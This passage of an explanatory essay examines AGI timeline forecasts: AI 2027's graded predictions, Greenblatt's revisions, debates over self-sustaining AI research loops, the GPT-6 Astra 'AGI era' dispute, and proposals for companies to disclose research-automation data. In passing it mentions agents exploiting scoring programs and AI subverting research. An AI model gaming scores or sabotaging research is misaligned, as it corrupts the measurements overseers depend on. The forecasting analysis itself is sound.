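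Lifland and colleagues published quickly and accept that their modeling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the conclusion. They warn that self-reported uplift may be too high and say the size of the speed-up depends on METR being right. Outsiders can check little of that because of Anthropic's redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is among those most alarmed, wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."

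Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been around 2030, so one report moved it by about three years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He criticizes forecasters for discounting what the companies were already telling them, and worries that some are now overreacting. A model whose output changes this much in three months can still be useful, but its dates should have much wider error bars than the range of methods in the table suggests.

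### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The most important objection to these models' dates for superintelligence is that AI's contribution to its own improvement may be too weak to keep growing. In a September essay for the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do more and more research on its own, but with diminishing returns unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

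The loop sustains itself only if *r*, the size of each gain relative to the one before, is at least 1. Naam estimates it at 0.1 to 0.2. At that rate, an initial gain of 10% would add up to only 11–12.5% in total, and even after a large initial gain, the later ones would soon become negligible.

Part of Naam's case is that agents inside AI companies are not close to working alone. At OpenAI, agents completed without help only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. According to an Anthropic chart, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously. AI 2027 had projected an 80% horizon of 11 hours by July 2026, 44 times what Naam calculated from OpenAI's data. He later put the scenario's overestimate at more than 100-fold, but credited the AI 2027 team with warning that real work might be harder than benchmark tasks.

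A 100-fold shortfall is less than seven doublings, and how soon agents could close it depends on how fast their task lengths grow. Between March and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 50% success grew 2.6-fold. At that pace, agents would close the gap in under three years. At 80% success, task lengths grew only about 1.3-fold, and closing the gap would take about ten years. Naam's argument is therefore much stronger if autonomous research requires high reliability on every step than if agents can check and repeat one another's work.

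The shortfall doesn't show how strong the loop is, because AI that mainly assists people can still speed up progress. But the 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic doesn't refute Naam, because it measures how much AI contributes now, not whether each gain leads to a larger one. His objection applies less to the earlier milestones. An Automated Coder, or even a superhuman researcher, could arrive without a self-sustaining loop if progress continues at its recent pace.

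Other estimates put the loop closer to the threshold. Tom Cunningham and colleagues, economists whose model Jaffe and Sherburn use, calculated that AI could sustain algorithmic progress if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised effective research effort by more than about 15.4%. From reported uplift they estimated about 9%, so the effect would have to be 1.7 times as strong, rather than five to ten times. They left out research taste. TasteVal's recent trend implies that better taste makes experiments about 15% more productive per point, in addition to the gain from AI doing research work faster.

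Adding taste makes the loop self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn find this only for a company where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of that money still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

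## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Many shorter-term forecasts from the past five years can now be checked, though it is too early to check forecasts of superintelligence. Some were about benchmark scores and others about effects outside the tests, such as revenue or faster research. A forecaster can predict the scores correctly and still misjudge these effects.

### Early forecasts of exam and mathematics scores

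In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 30, 2022. The actual scores were 50.3% on MATH and about 68% on MMLU, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), and forecasters had considered both results very unlikely. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast on a test of recognizing images altered to fool the model.

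The error on MATH depended on chance timing, because Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been a little too high. But the forecasters had not expected a score that high for years. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, and it gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

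Forecasts for the following year were better. The MATH record reached 69.6% by June 2023, and Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the results on both MATH and MMLU fell near the middle of his own forecasts and those on Metaculus. Hypermind's forecasters, however, were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%. Combining two existing models would already have given 74.2%.

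In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI and climate change. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what later happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
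| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The 2.3% probability for Olympiad gold is stronger evidence of a forecasting error than a low probability for one particular score, since a forecaster who is unsure should spread the probability over many scores. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the 2.3%. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

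### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for 2025 with the results at the end of the year.

| Quantity | At the start | Forecast | Result |
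|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

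The benchmark forecasts were good except for Cybench, though the two closest matches were partly due to luck. The RE-Bench result comes from a single model on five of the seven tasks. The FrontierMath result predates Epoch AI's correction of the test's many faulty problems. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but because of flaws in the test, a system without prior knowledge of the answers could score only roughly 84%. A forecaster could therefore have judged the models correctly and still missed the score.

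The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, has been too cautious on the questions that can already be checked. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. But that was five of 15 problems, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three.

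In spring 2026, the panel's experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. Naam's chart shows it closer to four hours. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. These forecasts imply that the horizon would more than double in eight months, then take at least three years to grow another 2.4-fold. Individual experts may not have believed this, since each median comes from a separate question, but METR's data showed no sign of such a slowdown.

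Extending a trend worked better for ForecastBench, which compares how well AI systems and superforecasters predict real events. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026. It probably did by July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The exact date is uncertain because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust for differences between the questions.

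### Effects outside the tests

The AI Digest survey's forecasters did worse on revenue than on any benchmark. Of those who gave an 80% interval, only 58% had one that included the actual revenue, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. But many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

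Forecasters expected public concern about AI to more than quadruple, but it barely rose. Customers, however, paid for AI sooner than forecasters expected, so real-world effects do not always lag behind benchmark scores.

Forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and other weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give a beginner much help with a weapon of mass destruction.

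Mathematical discoveries came early too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. AI solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in the year after the survey. One early success doesn't prove that 60% was too low, but it shows that a forecaster could have predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score to within a point without foreseeing a major discovery nine months later.

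### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario contains dated predictions of both test scores and real-world effects. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from about December 2027 to mid-2029.

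The 65% depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions by category so that computing wouldn't dominate, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. To see why the averages differ, suppose progress was at full pace on the seven computing predictions and at 55% of that pace on the other eight, which fall into four categories. The direct average is then (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.55)/15 = 76%, but the average of the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.55)/5 = 64%.

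OpenAI's revenue was on schedule, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, later than the June date in the scenario.

The forecasters expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Whether METR's 80% time horizon grew on schedule depends on which curve counts as the prediction. It grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation from the scenario's timelines model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the forecasters originally published, which contained an error.

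Uplift was well behind the forecast, partly because the forecasters had started too high. They lowered their estimate for early 2025 after METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down, and their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the year. In a later comment, the AI Futures Project conceded that uplift had grown significantly during the year and that the grade was arguably too harsh.

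By August 2026 the project put the overall pace at roughly 70% to 90%. This doesn't show that progress sped up, because the forecasters had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had done badly, and the late-2025 computing predictions, which had mostly done well. The largest error was now in the prediction of public salience, measured by the share of Americans who name technology as the country's top problem. This was a real mistake, but it is weak evidence about the speed of AI development, and leaving it out would raise the estimated pace.

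The uplift prediction now looks more accurate than the February grade suggested. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. Based on METR's October assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making overall progress there about 1.7 times as fast. The two quantities aren't identical, but they are close enough that the effect may have arrived nearly on time. But Naam found the scenario more than 100-fold too optimistic about the length of tasks that agents complete reliably inside companies. The project grades this item on METR's test tasks, so a pace of 70% to 90% is compatible with a very large error about everyday work.

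### Ryan Greenblatt's revisions

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, he lowered it to 15%, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). His estimate for the start of 2033 fell less, from 50% to 45%.

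He changed his view because of METR's time horizon. He had thought it plausible that much more reinforcement learning would produce a 50% horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. The horizon was still growing faster than its historical average, doubling about every 135 days. He became less confident because he had thought there was a fair chance of a sudden jump, and none came. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days from then on.

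A few months later, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 a 6% chance of coming true. He wrote that METR's trend implied time horizons of about 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached three hours at 80% success in May, about seven months early.

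Greenblatt also worked out intermediate milestones to make Anthropic's prediction testable. By September 2026, AI would have to complete most of the engineering tasks at an AI company that take a person many months. OpenAI's figures for October suggest that its agents completed about half of the tasks that take a little over two hours. Progress on METR's tasks was faster than Greenblatt's trend, but progress on company work was far slower than the milestones he derived from Anthropic's prediction.

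By March 2026 he had raised his estimate for the end of 2028 to just under 30%, as he explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Part of the increase comes from using a slightly easier milestone; his estimate for full automation was about 26%. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations on benchmarks and in use, and Opus 4.6 then did so again. He had also seen agents complete software projects that would take people months or years, when the agents could easily test their own work.

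His earlier forecast had underestimated how much easy testing helps agents. He had expected their time horizons on easily tested projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought the ratio was around 20, possibly over 100. An agent that can test its work keeps finding and fixing its mistakes, so a bad decision seldom ruins the project. In his own trials, agents did three to 12 months' worth of useful work on large software projects, but only a few days' to a little over a week's worth on a hard AI research task, where the main difficulty was finding good ideas. He thought agents' judgment was improving much more slowly than their general ability to work as agents.

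### Knowledge scores as predictors

Knowledge scores had no visible role in either of Greenblatt's changes of mind. Other forecasters mostly tried to predict the scores rather than use them as evidence for something else. The record therefore shows how well people can forecast MMLU scores, but not how useful those scores are for predicting research ability. Testing that would have required forecasters to write down in, say, 2022 what a given MMLU score implied for research in 2025.

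The record counts against the idea that high knowledge scores bring immediate effects on research. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by early 2025, when AI tools still made the programmers in METR's trial 19% slower. By late 2026 AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic a good deal. The MMLU scores may have been an early sign of this or irrelevant to it, and a single sequence of events isn't enough to tell which.

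The case for time horizons as predictors is stronger, since Greenblatt used them to make dated forecasts that others could check. But he was forecasting later time horizons, which are easier to predict than effects on research. Revenue measures an effect directly, though it reflects sales as well as ability.

The questions in a survey also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would, because one unexpectedly good model can make every forecast too low. If forecasting errors on five benchmarks have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, they contain about as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.7) ≈ 1.3 independent errors.

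Skill at predicting scores also does not identify whose AGI date to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-term risks. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if they disagree about what the scores mean. To test that disagreement, both would have to predict the same later effect, such as uplift at a particular company in 2028, and say in advance which indicator they had used, which a panel such as LEAP could ask them to do.

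## Competing proposals for which indicators to use

Most people who propose indicators of progress toward AGI agree that test scores are not enough. They disagree about what to add: data from inside AI companies, signs the public can see, research judged by people, or measures of the whole economy.

### Productivity and authority inside companies

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who came third among forecasters predicting AI's progress in 2025, wants evidence from real work before anyone sounds an alarm. Mogensen and Stockton summarize her reasons in *Beyond benchmarks*: benchmark tasks are clean and self-contained, unlike real work; tests saturate and need replacing; and companies decide when to publish their scores. She would rather watch productivity, especially at AI companies, because the effects of a self-improvement loop should appear there first.

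One of Cotra's indicators is the share of code changes that AI mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Company leaders more often quote the share that AI wrote, which could be high even if people check every line. If AI writes 80% of changes and reviews 50%, the share it both writes and reviews could be from 30% to 50%. Cotra would also track how much high-level decision-making companies hand over to AI, and she wants them to run randomized trials when they give staff new tools. Companies could run these trials more easily than METR because they control who gets a new model first, whereas METR's volunteers increasingly refuse to work without AI.

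The authority a company gives AI is an imperfect sign of the AI's ability, though. A company in a hurry could stop reviewing code that still needs review, and Cotra's share would rise without any improvement in AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the proportion of AI-produced work with defects, broken down by how much oversight the work received. If AI took over more of the reviewing and defects did not increase, the case for real progress would be much stronger.

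### Signs that outsiders can see

Steve Newman, president of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, also thinks the most important question is probably how much AI speeds up AI research. But he doubted anyone outside the AI companies would know the answer, so around the start of 2025 he listed signs the public could observe. His *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. It compares a slow scenario, in which AI has not drastically changed the world by 2035, with a fast one, in which AGI could arrive around the end of 2028 at the earliest.

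In the slow scenario, AI improves mainly at self-contained problems with clear answers. In the fast one, it also improves at tasks without clear answers, and agents work for hours on the open internet without falling for scams. Ordinary users adopt AI, not just enthusiasts, and spending on data centers keeps growing geometrically. Researchers make about one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, probably including a way for AI to keep learning as it works. Newman expected that, if the fast scenario was right, there would be major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

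The results so far are mixed. AI scores nearly perfectly on the hardest FrontierMath problems, which Newman would count toward the fast scenario, and agents have completed some software projects that would take people months. But reviewers rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations, and OpenAI's agents are dependable only on short tasks. An uplift of 2 would not distinguish the scenarios, because AI doubles the pace of human AI researchers even in the slow one.

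In a comment on the list, Greenblatt suggested a different milestone, AI that does most of a research engineer's job and makes a company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times as fast. He gave this about a 20% chance by January 2027. He suspected that reaching it would barely change Newman's view of whether AGI would arrive by 2030, because Newman was waiting for breakthroughs. Greenblatt thought that companies could reach the milestone by scaling up existing methods, and that full automation might follow quickly.

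Another commenter expected AI to at most double the pace of research, because experiments already occupied all the processors and choosing good experiments took senior researchers' judgment. This commenter and Greenblatt are partly talking about different quantities. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt measures only the labor that goes into research, and notes that speeding up labor fivefold need not speed up research fivefold. If output grows with labor to the power of about 0.4, as OpenAI's survey answers implied, ten times the labor with the same computing power gives only 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5 times the output.

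The commenter also doubted the tenfold gain in labor. Greenblatt's date is a month away, and the available evidence can't settle even that question, because estimates of uplift at leading companies range from about twofold to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

### Indicators for each kind of research work

Toner and colleagues recommend collecting several kinds of indicator: measures of broad ability, benchmarks of AI research, and data from inside companies. The first two can give early warning, because AI acquires a skill before companies put it to use. Company data usually come later but reflect real work. The workshop report rates three indicators as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of tasks that AI can complete, the pace at which training techniques improve, and the impressions of AI researchers. It rates the ability to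 handle messy tasks and to learn on the fly as just as valuable, but few good measures of either exist.

The report also sorts AI research tasks into ascending levels, from engineering to running experiments, then proposing ideas, and finally setting strategy. When it came out in January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy. TasteVal has since filled part of that gap, although people still supply its goals and usually its metric.

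Evidence about strategy may appear only shortly before AI can do all AI research, so the report suggests measuring how fast AI climbs the lower rungs. That works only if the rungs are about equally far apart. They may not be, since Greenblatt's impression is that judgment improves much more slowly than other agent skills.

One of the company indicators tests an idea adapted from Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*. In this "expanding pie" model, AI takes over some research tasks, but people keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. AI could then automate every task on a list drawn up in 2025 while researchers remained essential. To detect this, companies would have to record the new tasks their researchers take on as well as the old ones they give up.

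### Human judges or repeatable tests

Kapoor and his co-author, Arvind Narayanan, favor open-ended tasks judged by people, mainly because benchmarks leave out much of what is difficult for AI. A reviewer can object that an experiment was too small or that a conclusion doesn't follow, even if nobody anticipated that mistake when setting the task. The shadow evaluations are the fullest example of this approach.

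In an essay, Epoch AI similarly argues for regularly testing AI on the actual tasks of people's jobs. It compares current practice to searching under a streetlight, because researchers mostly track what benchmarks can easily measure. It accepts that human judgments of real work would be less rigorous than benchmarks.

The case for standard benchmarks is that anyone can run the same test on many models, cheaply and in the same way. Toner and colleagues value the detailed, reproducible measurements that benchmarks provide. Benchmarks also produce long data series. METR's time horizons cover models back to 2019, and researchers can run a new test on any old model that is still available. By contrast, a company that didn't measure uplift in 2023 can't go back and do it now. Human judges' standards may also rise as they get used to better AI.

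Judging is also expensive. If the share of AI papers that reviewers would accept rose from 10% to 30% in a year, each round of testing would need about 60 papers for an 80% chance of detecting the change. At the shadow evaluations' model budget of $3,000 per paper, a round could cost $180,000, not including processors or reviewers.

Benchmarks cost little, but their main problem is that, as Chan and colleagues point out, scores can show that AI is getting closer to automating research without showing how far it still has to go. Occasional tests with human judges could help estimate that distance, while benchmarks track changes between tests.

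### What AI researchers would accept as evidence

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and asked what would change their minds. Coding ability came up in eight interviews, often with METR's time horizon as the measure. Five participants mentioned demonstrations, such as AI inventing an algorithm or training a model by itself. One wanted to see 10,000 lines of correct code, and another wanted to see a tenfold uplift.

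AI has since made famous mathematical discoveries, but people still disagree about whether it can automate AI research. Those who change their minds after a demonstration are mostly people who thought the feat impossible, and many participants had a narrower doubt. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having ideas, and they often expected AI to find the ideas harder. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas and the real difficulty was telling good ones from bad.

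In an interview study, researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff see new models first, but AI enthusiasts are also more likely to take those jobs, and the companies gain from high expectations. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, and the sample was not random, so the study is better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view.

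### Whether research automation is the right target

Two METR researchers study recursive self-improvement to forecast what AI will be able to do, according to a July note (METR, 2026). Research automation is then one input to a forecast, and its value as an indicator of AGI depends on whether skill at AI research carries over to other work.

Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether AI good enough to automate AI research would also succeed at many other tasks. Some found it obvious that it would, while others thought it would need costly new data for each field. The answer depends partly on how much data AI needs to learn a new task and partly on how much a field relies on trial and error. If a materials project takes ten rounds of laboratory tests at three weeks each, an AI that plans every round instantly still needs 30 weeks, unless it can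 use fewer rounds or automate the laboratory.

For definitions like Newman's, measuring economic output avoids the problem of carry-over because it covers all paid work. But it is a late signal, since habit and regulation can delay the use of AI long after it becomes capable. Newman warns against taking such delays as evidence that AGI is far away. Tests of breadth, such as those covering Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, can reveal a missing skill earlier, but they don't show whether its absence matters commercially.

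*If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* argues against forecasting AGI, since there is no agreed test for it and people care about how capable AI is rather than how general. It suggests forecasting specific abilities, effects or conditions for a catastrophe instead. The choice of indicator then depends on its purpose. A government preparing for job losses needs economic data, while someone worried about losing control of AI has more reason to watch research automation.

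Recursive self-improvement, which Willison called OpenAI's "new AGI" in September, is also vague. That month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Both statements can be true because the definition of a research intern allows human direction and sets no success rate.

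### The "AGI era" dispute

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day say AGI was created around the time of this model. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's launch material listed perfect or nearly perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, a hacking test. The company also stressed that Astra could finish long computer tasks with little supervision.

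Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Astra met only one or two of the ten criteria in Marcus's own definition. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he also argued that good results on particular benchmarks do not show general ability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch.

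Critics also questioned the scores. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. On the standard setup, which deletes that reasoning, it scored 62.7%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the other better shows what Astra can do when it remembers what it has tried. The ARC Prize Foundation called Astra the best model it had tested, but said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI because the benchmark's puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

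Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes further objections. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticized OpenAI for changing figures after the launch. For example, it cut Astra's published rate of made-up answers from 4.2% to 2.0%, then restored the original number. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, Astra scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did worse than Sol at customer support and at reasoning across long documents. These results are evidence against a large improvement in every area, but they don't establish how far either model is from AGI.

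OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra's scores on the benchmarks most relevant to this definition were among its least impressive. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business processes. Determining whether Astra meets the definition would also require human scores on the same tasks.

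### The indicators compared

| Indicator | Leads or lags wide use of AI | AGI-level value known? | Can be gamed? | Saturates? | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmarks | Leads | No | Easily | Yes | Yes, for released models |
| Self-improvement benchmarks | Leads | No | Easily | Some do | Yes, for released models |
| Time horizon | Leads | Disputed | Partly | When long tasks run out | Yes, for released models |
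| Open-ended work judged by people | Leads | Roughly | With difficulty | Slowly | Yes, for released models |
| Uplift | Leads | Roughly | Surveys easily, trials less so | No | Rarely |
| Work and authority given to AI | Leads slightly | Roughly | Yes | At 100% | Rarely |
| Pace of model improvement | Leads | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Economic output | Lags | For some definitions | With difficulty | No | Yes |

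The timing is relative to AI's use across the economy. Uplift and the authority given to AI lag too when measured against AI's abilities, because companies need time to adopt a new model and learn to trust it.

No benchmark has an accepted AGI-level score, and AI 2027's two forecasters chose very different time-horizon thresholds. Uplift has an endpoint that is easier to interpret, and human judges can at least compare an AI's work with a professional's. An economic definition can include a threshold, such as Newman's 95%. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that the more concrete a regulatory threshold is, the less closely it matches the risk people care about.

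The ratings for gaming reflect how easily someone could raise an indicator without improving the AI. Developers can train on questions like those in a test, and agents can exploit a scoring program. Staff can exaggerate in a survey, and managers can stop reviewing code. Polished writing might impress human judges, but an expert who checks the experiments is harder to fool. National output is difficult to manipulate, though it changes for many reasons unrelated to AI.

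Uplift, economic output and time horizon have no fixed maximum, but METR ran short of tasks long enough to measure time horizon. Some self-improvement benchmarks also have open-ended scores, while others, such as PaperBench, stop at 100%.

How much outsiders can see depends on whether companies release their best models. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 20 participants clearly addressed this question. Half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. Redwood Research expects that company employees could tell fairly easily whether AI had automated AI research, but that outsiders might learn of it later.

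### Proposals for releasing private data

According to Sarma and colleagues, companies do not systematically report how much of their AI research they have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in new models comes from AI's ideas. Some companies volunteer related data. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's September report unusually detailed, and Anthropic has published internal figures on how AI speeds up its work. But Toner and colleagues note that voluntary releases are patchy and that companies have a motive to choose figures that will attract investors.

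Cotra suggests that companies publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. This would make it harder for the leading company to sell models slightly better than its competitors' while keeping a far better one secret, as happens in the AI 2027 scenario. The rule would also have to specify when companies must test their models, or a company could avoid disclosure by postponing the test.

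Another option is pooled reporting, in which companies send data to a third party that publishes only an industry-wide figure. Cotra doubts this would protect anyone's secrets, because with so few leading companies, people could guess whose data had changed. An average could also hide the most important development. If two companies have an uplift of 1.3 and a third has 4, the average is 2.2. Publishing the highest value would solve that problem but make the company easier to identify.

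Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. Suitable data include AI's role in high-stakes decisions, cases of AI subverting research, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. This share is relatively easy to calculate, but it rises whenever a company buys more processors, whether or not AI does more of the research.

A government agency could also collect each company's data in confidence, much as central banks do with financial institutions. Cotra sees the appeal but thinks a small agency would struggle to interpret the evidence quickly or to convince the public of an emergency. She prefers public data because researchers are still working out which indicators matter and need to debate them openly. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes both public disclosure and a stronger agency,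 with at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its conditions for new policies include not systematically disadvantaging cautious companies and not creating a regulator that politicians or others are likely to misuse.

In its September report, OpenAI supports compulsory public tracking of progress toward recursive self-improvement, by itself and other companies. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal requirements could make companies more guarded about what they now share informally, and could lock in indicators that soon become outdated. OpenAI changed its own method of measuring agents' success between September and November, so the worry about outdated indicators is realistic. But if every company can change its method at will, nobody can follow a trend. One compromise is to require a few stable public measures and let companies give the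 government more detailed data that can change over time.

Better data on these indicators would still leave open how to respond to them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that Chan and colleagues do not specify what level of automation would be excessive. It also finds that existing proposals for pacing AI development lack an advance commitment to proceed only if the people responsible can show that they understand what they are building.
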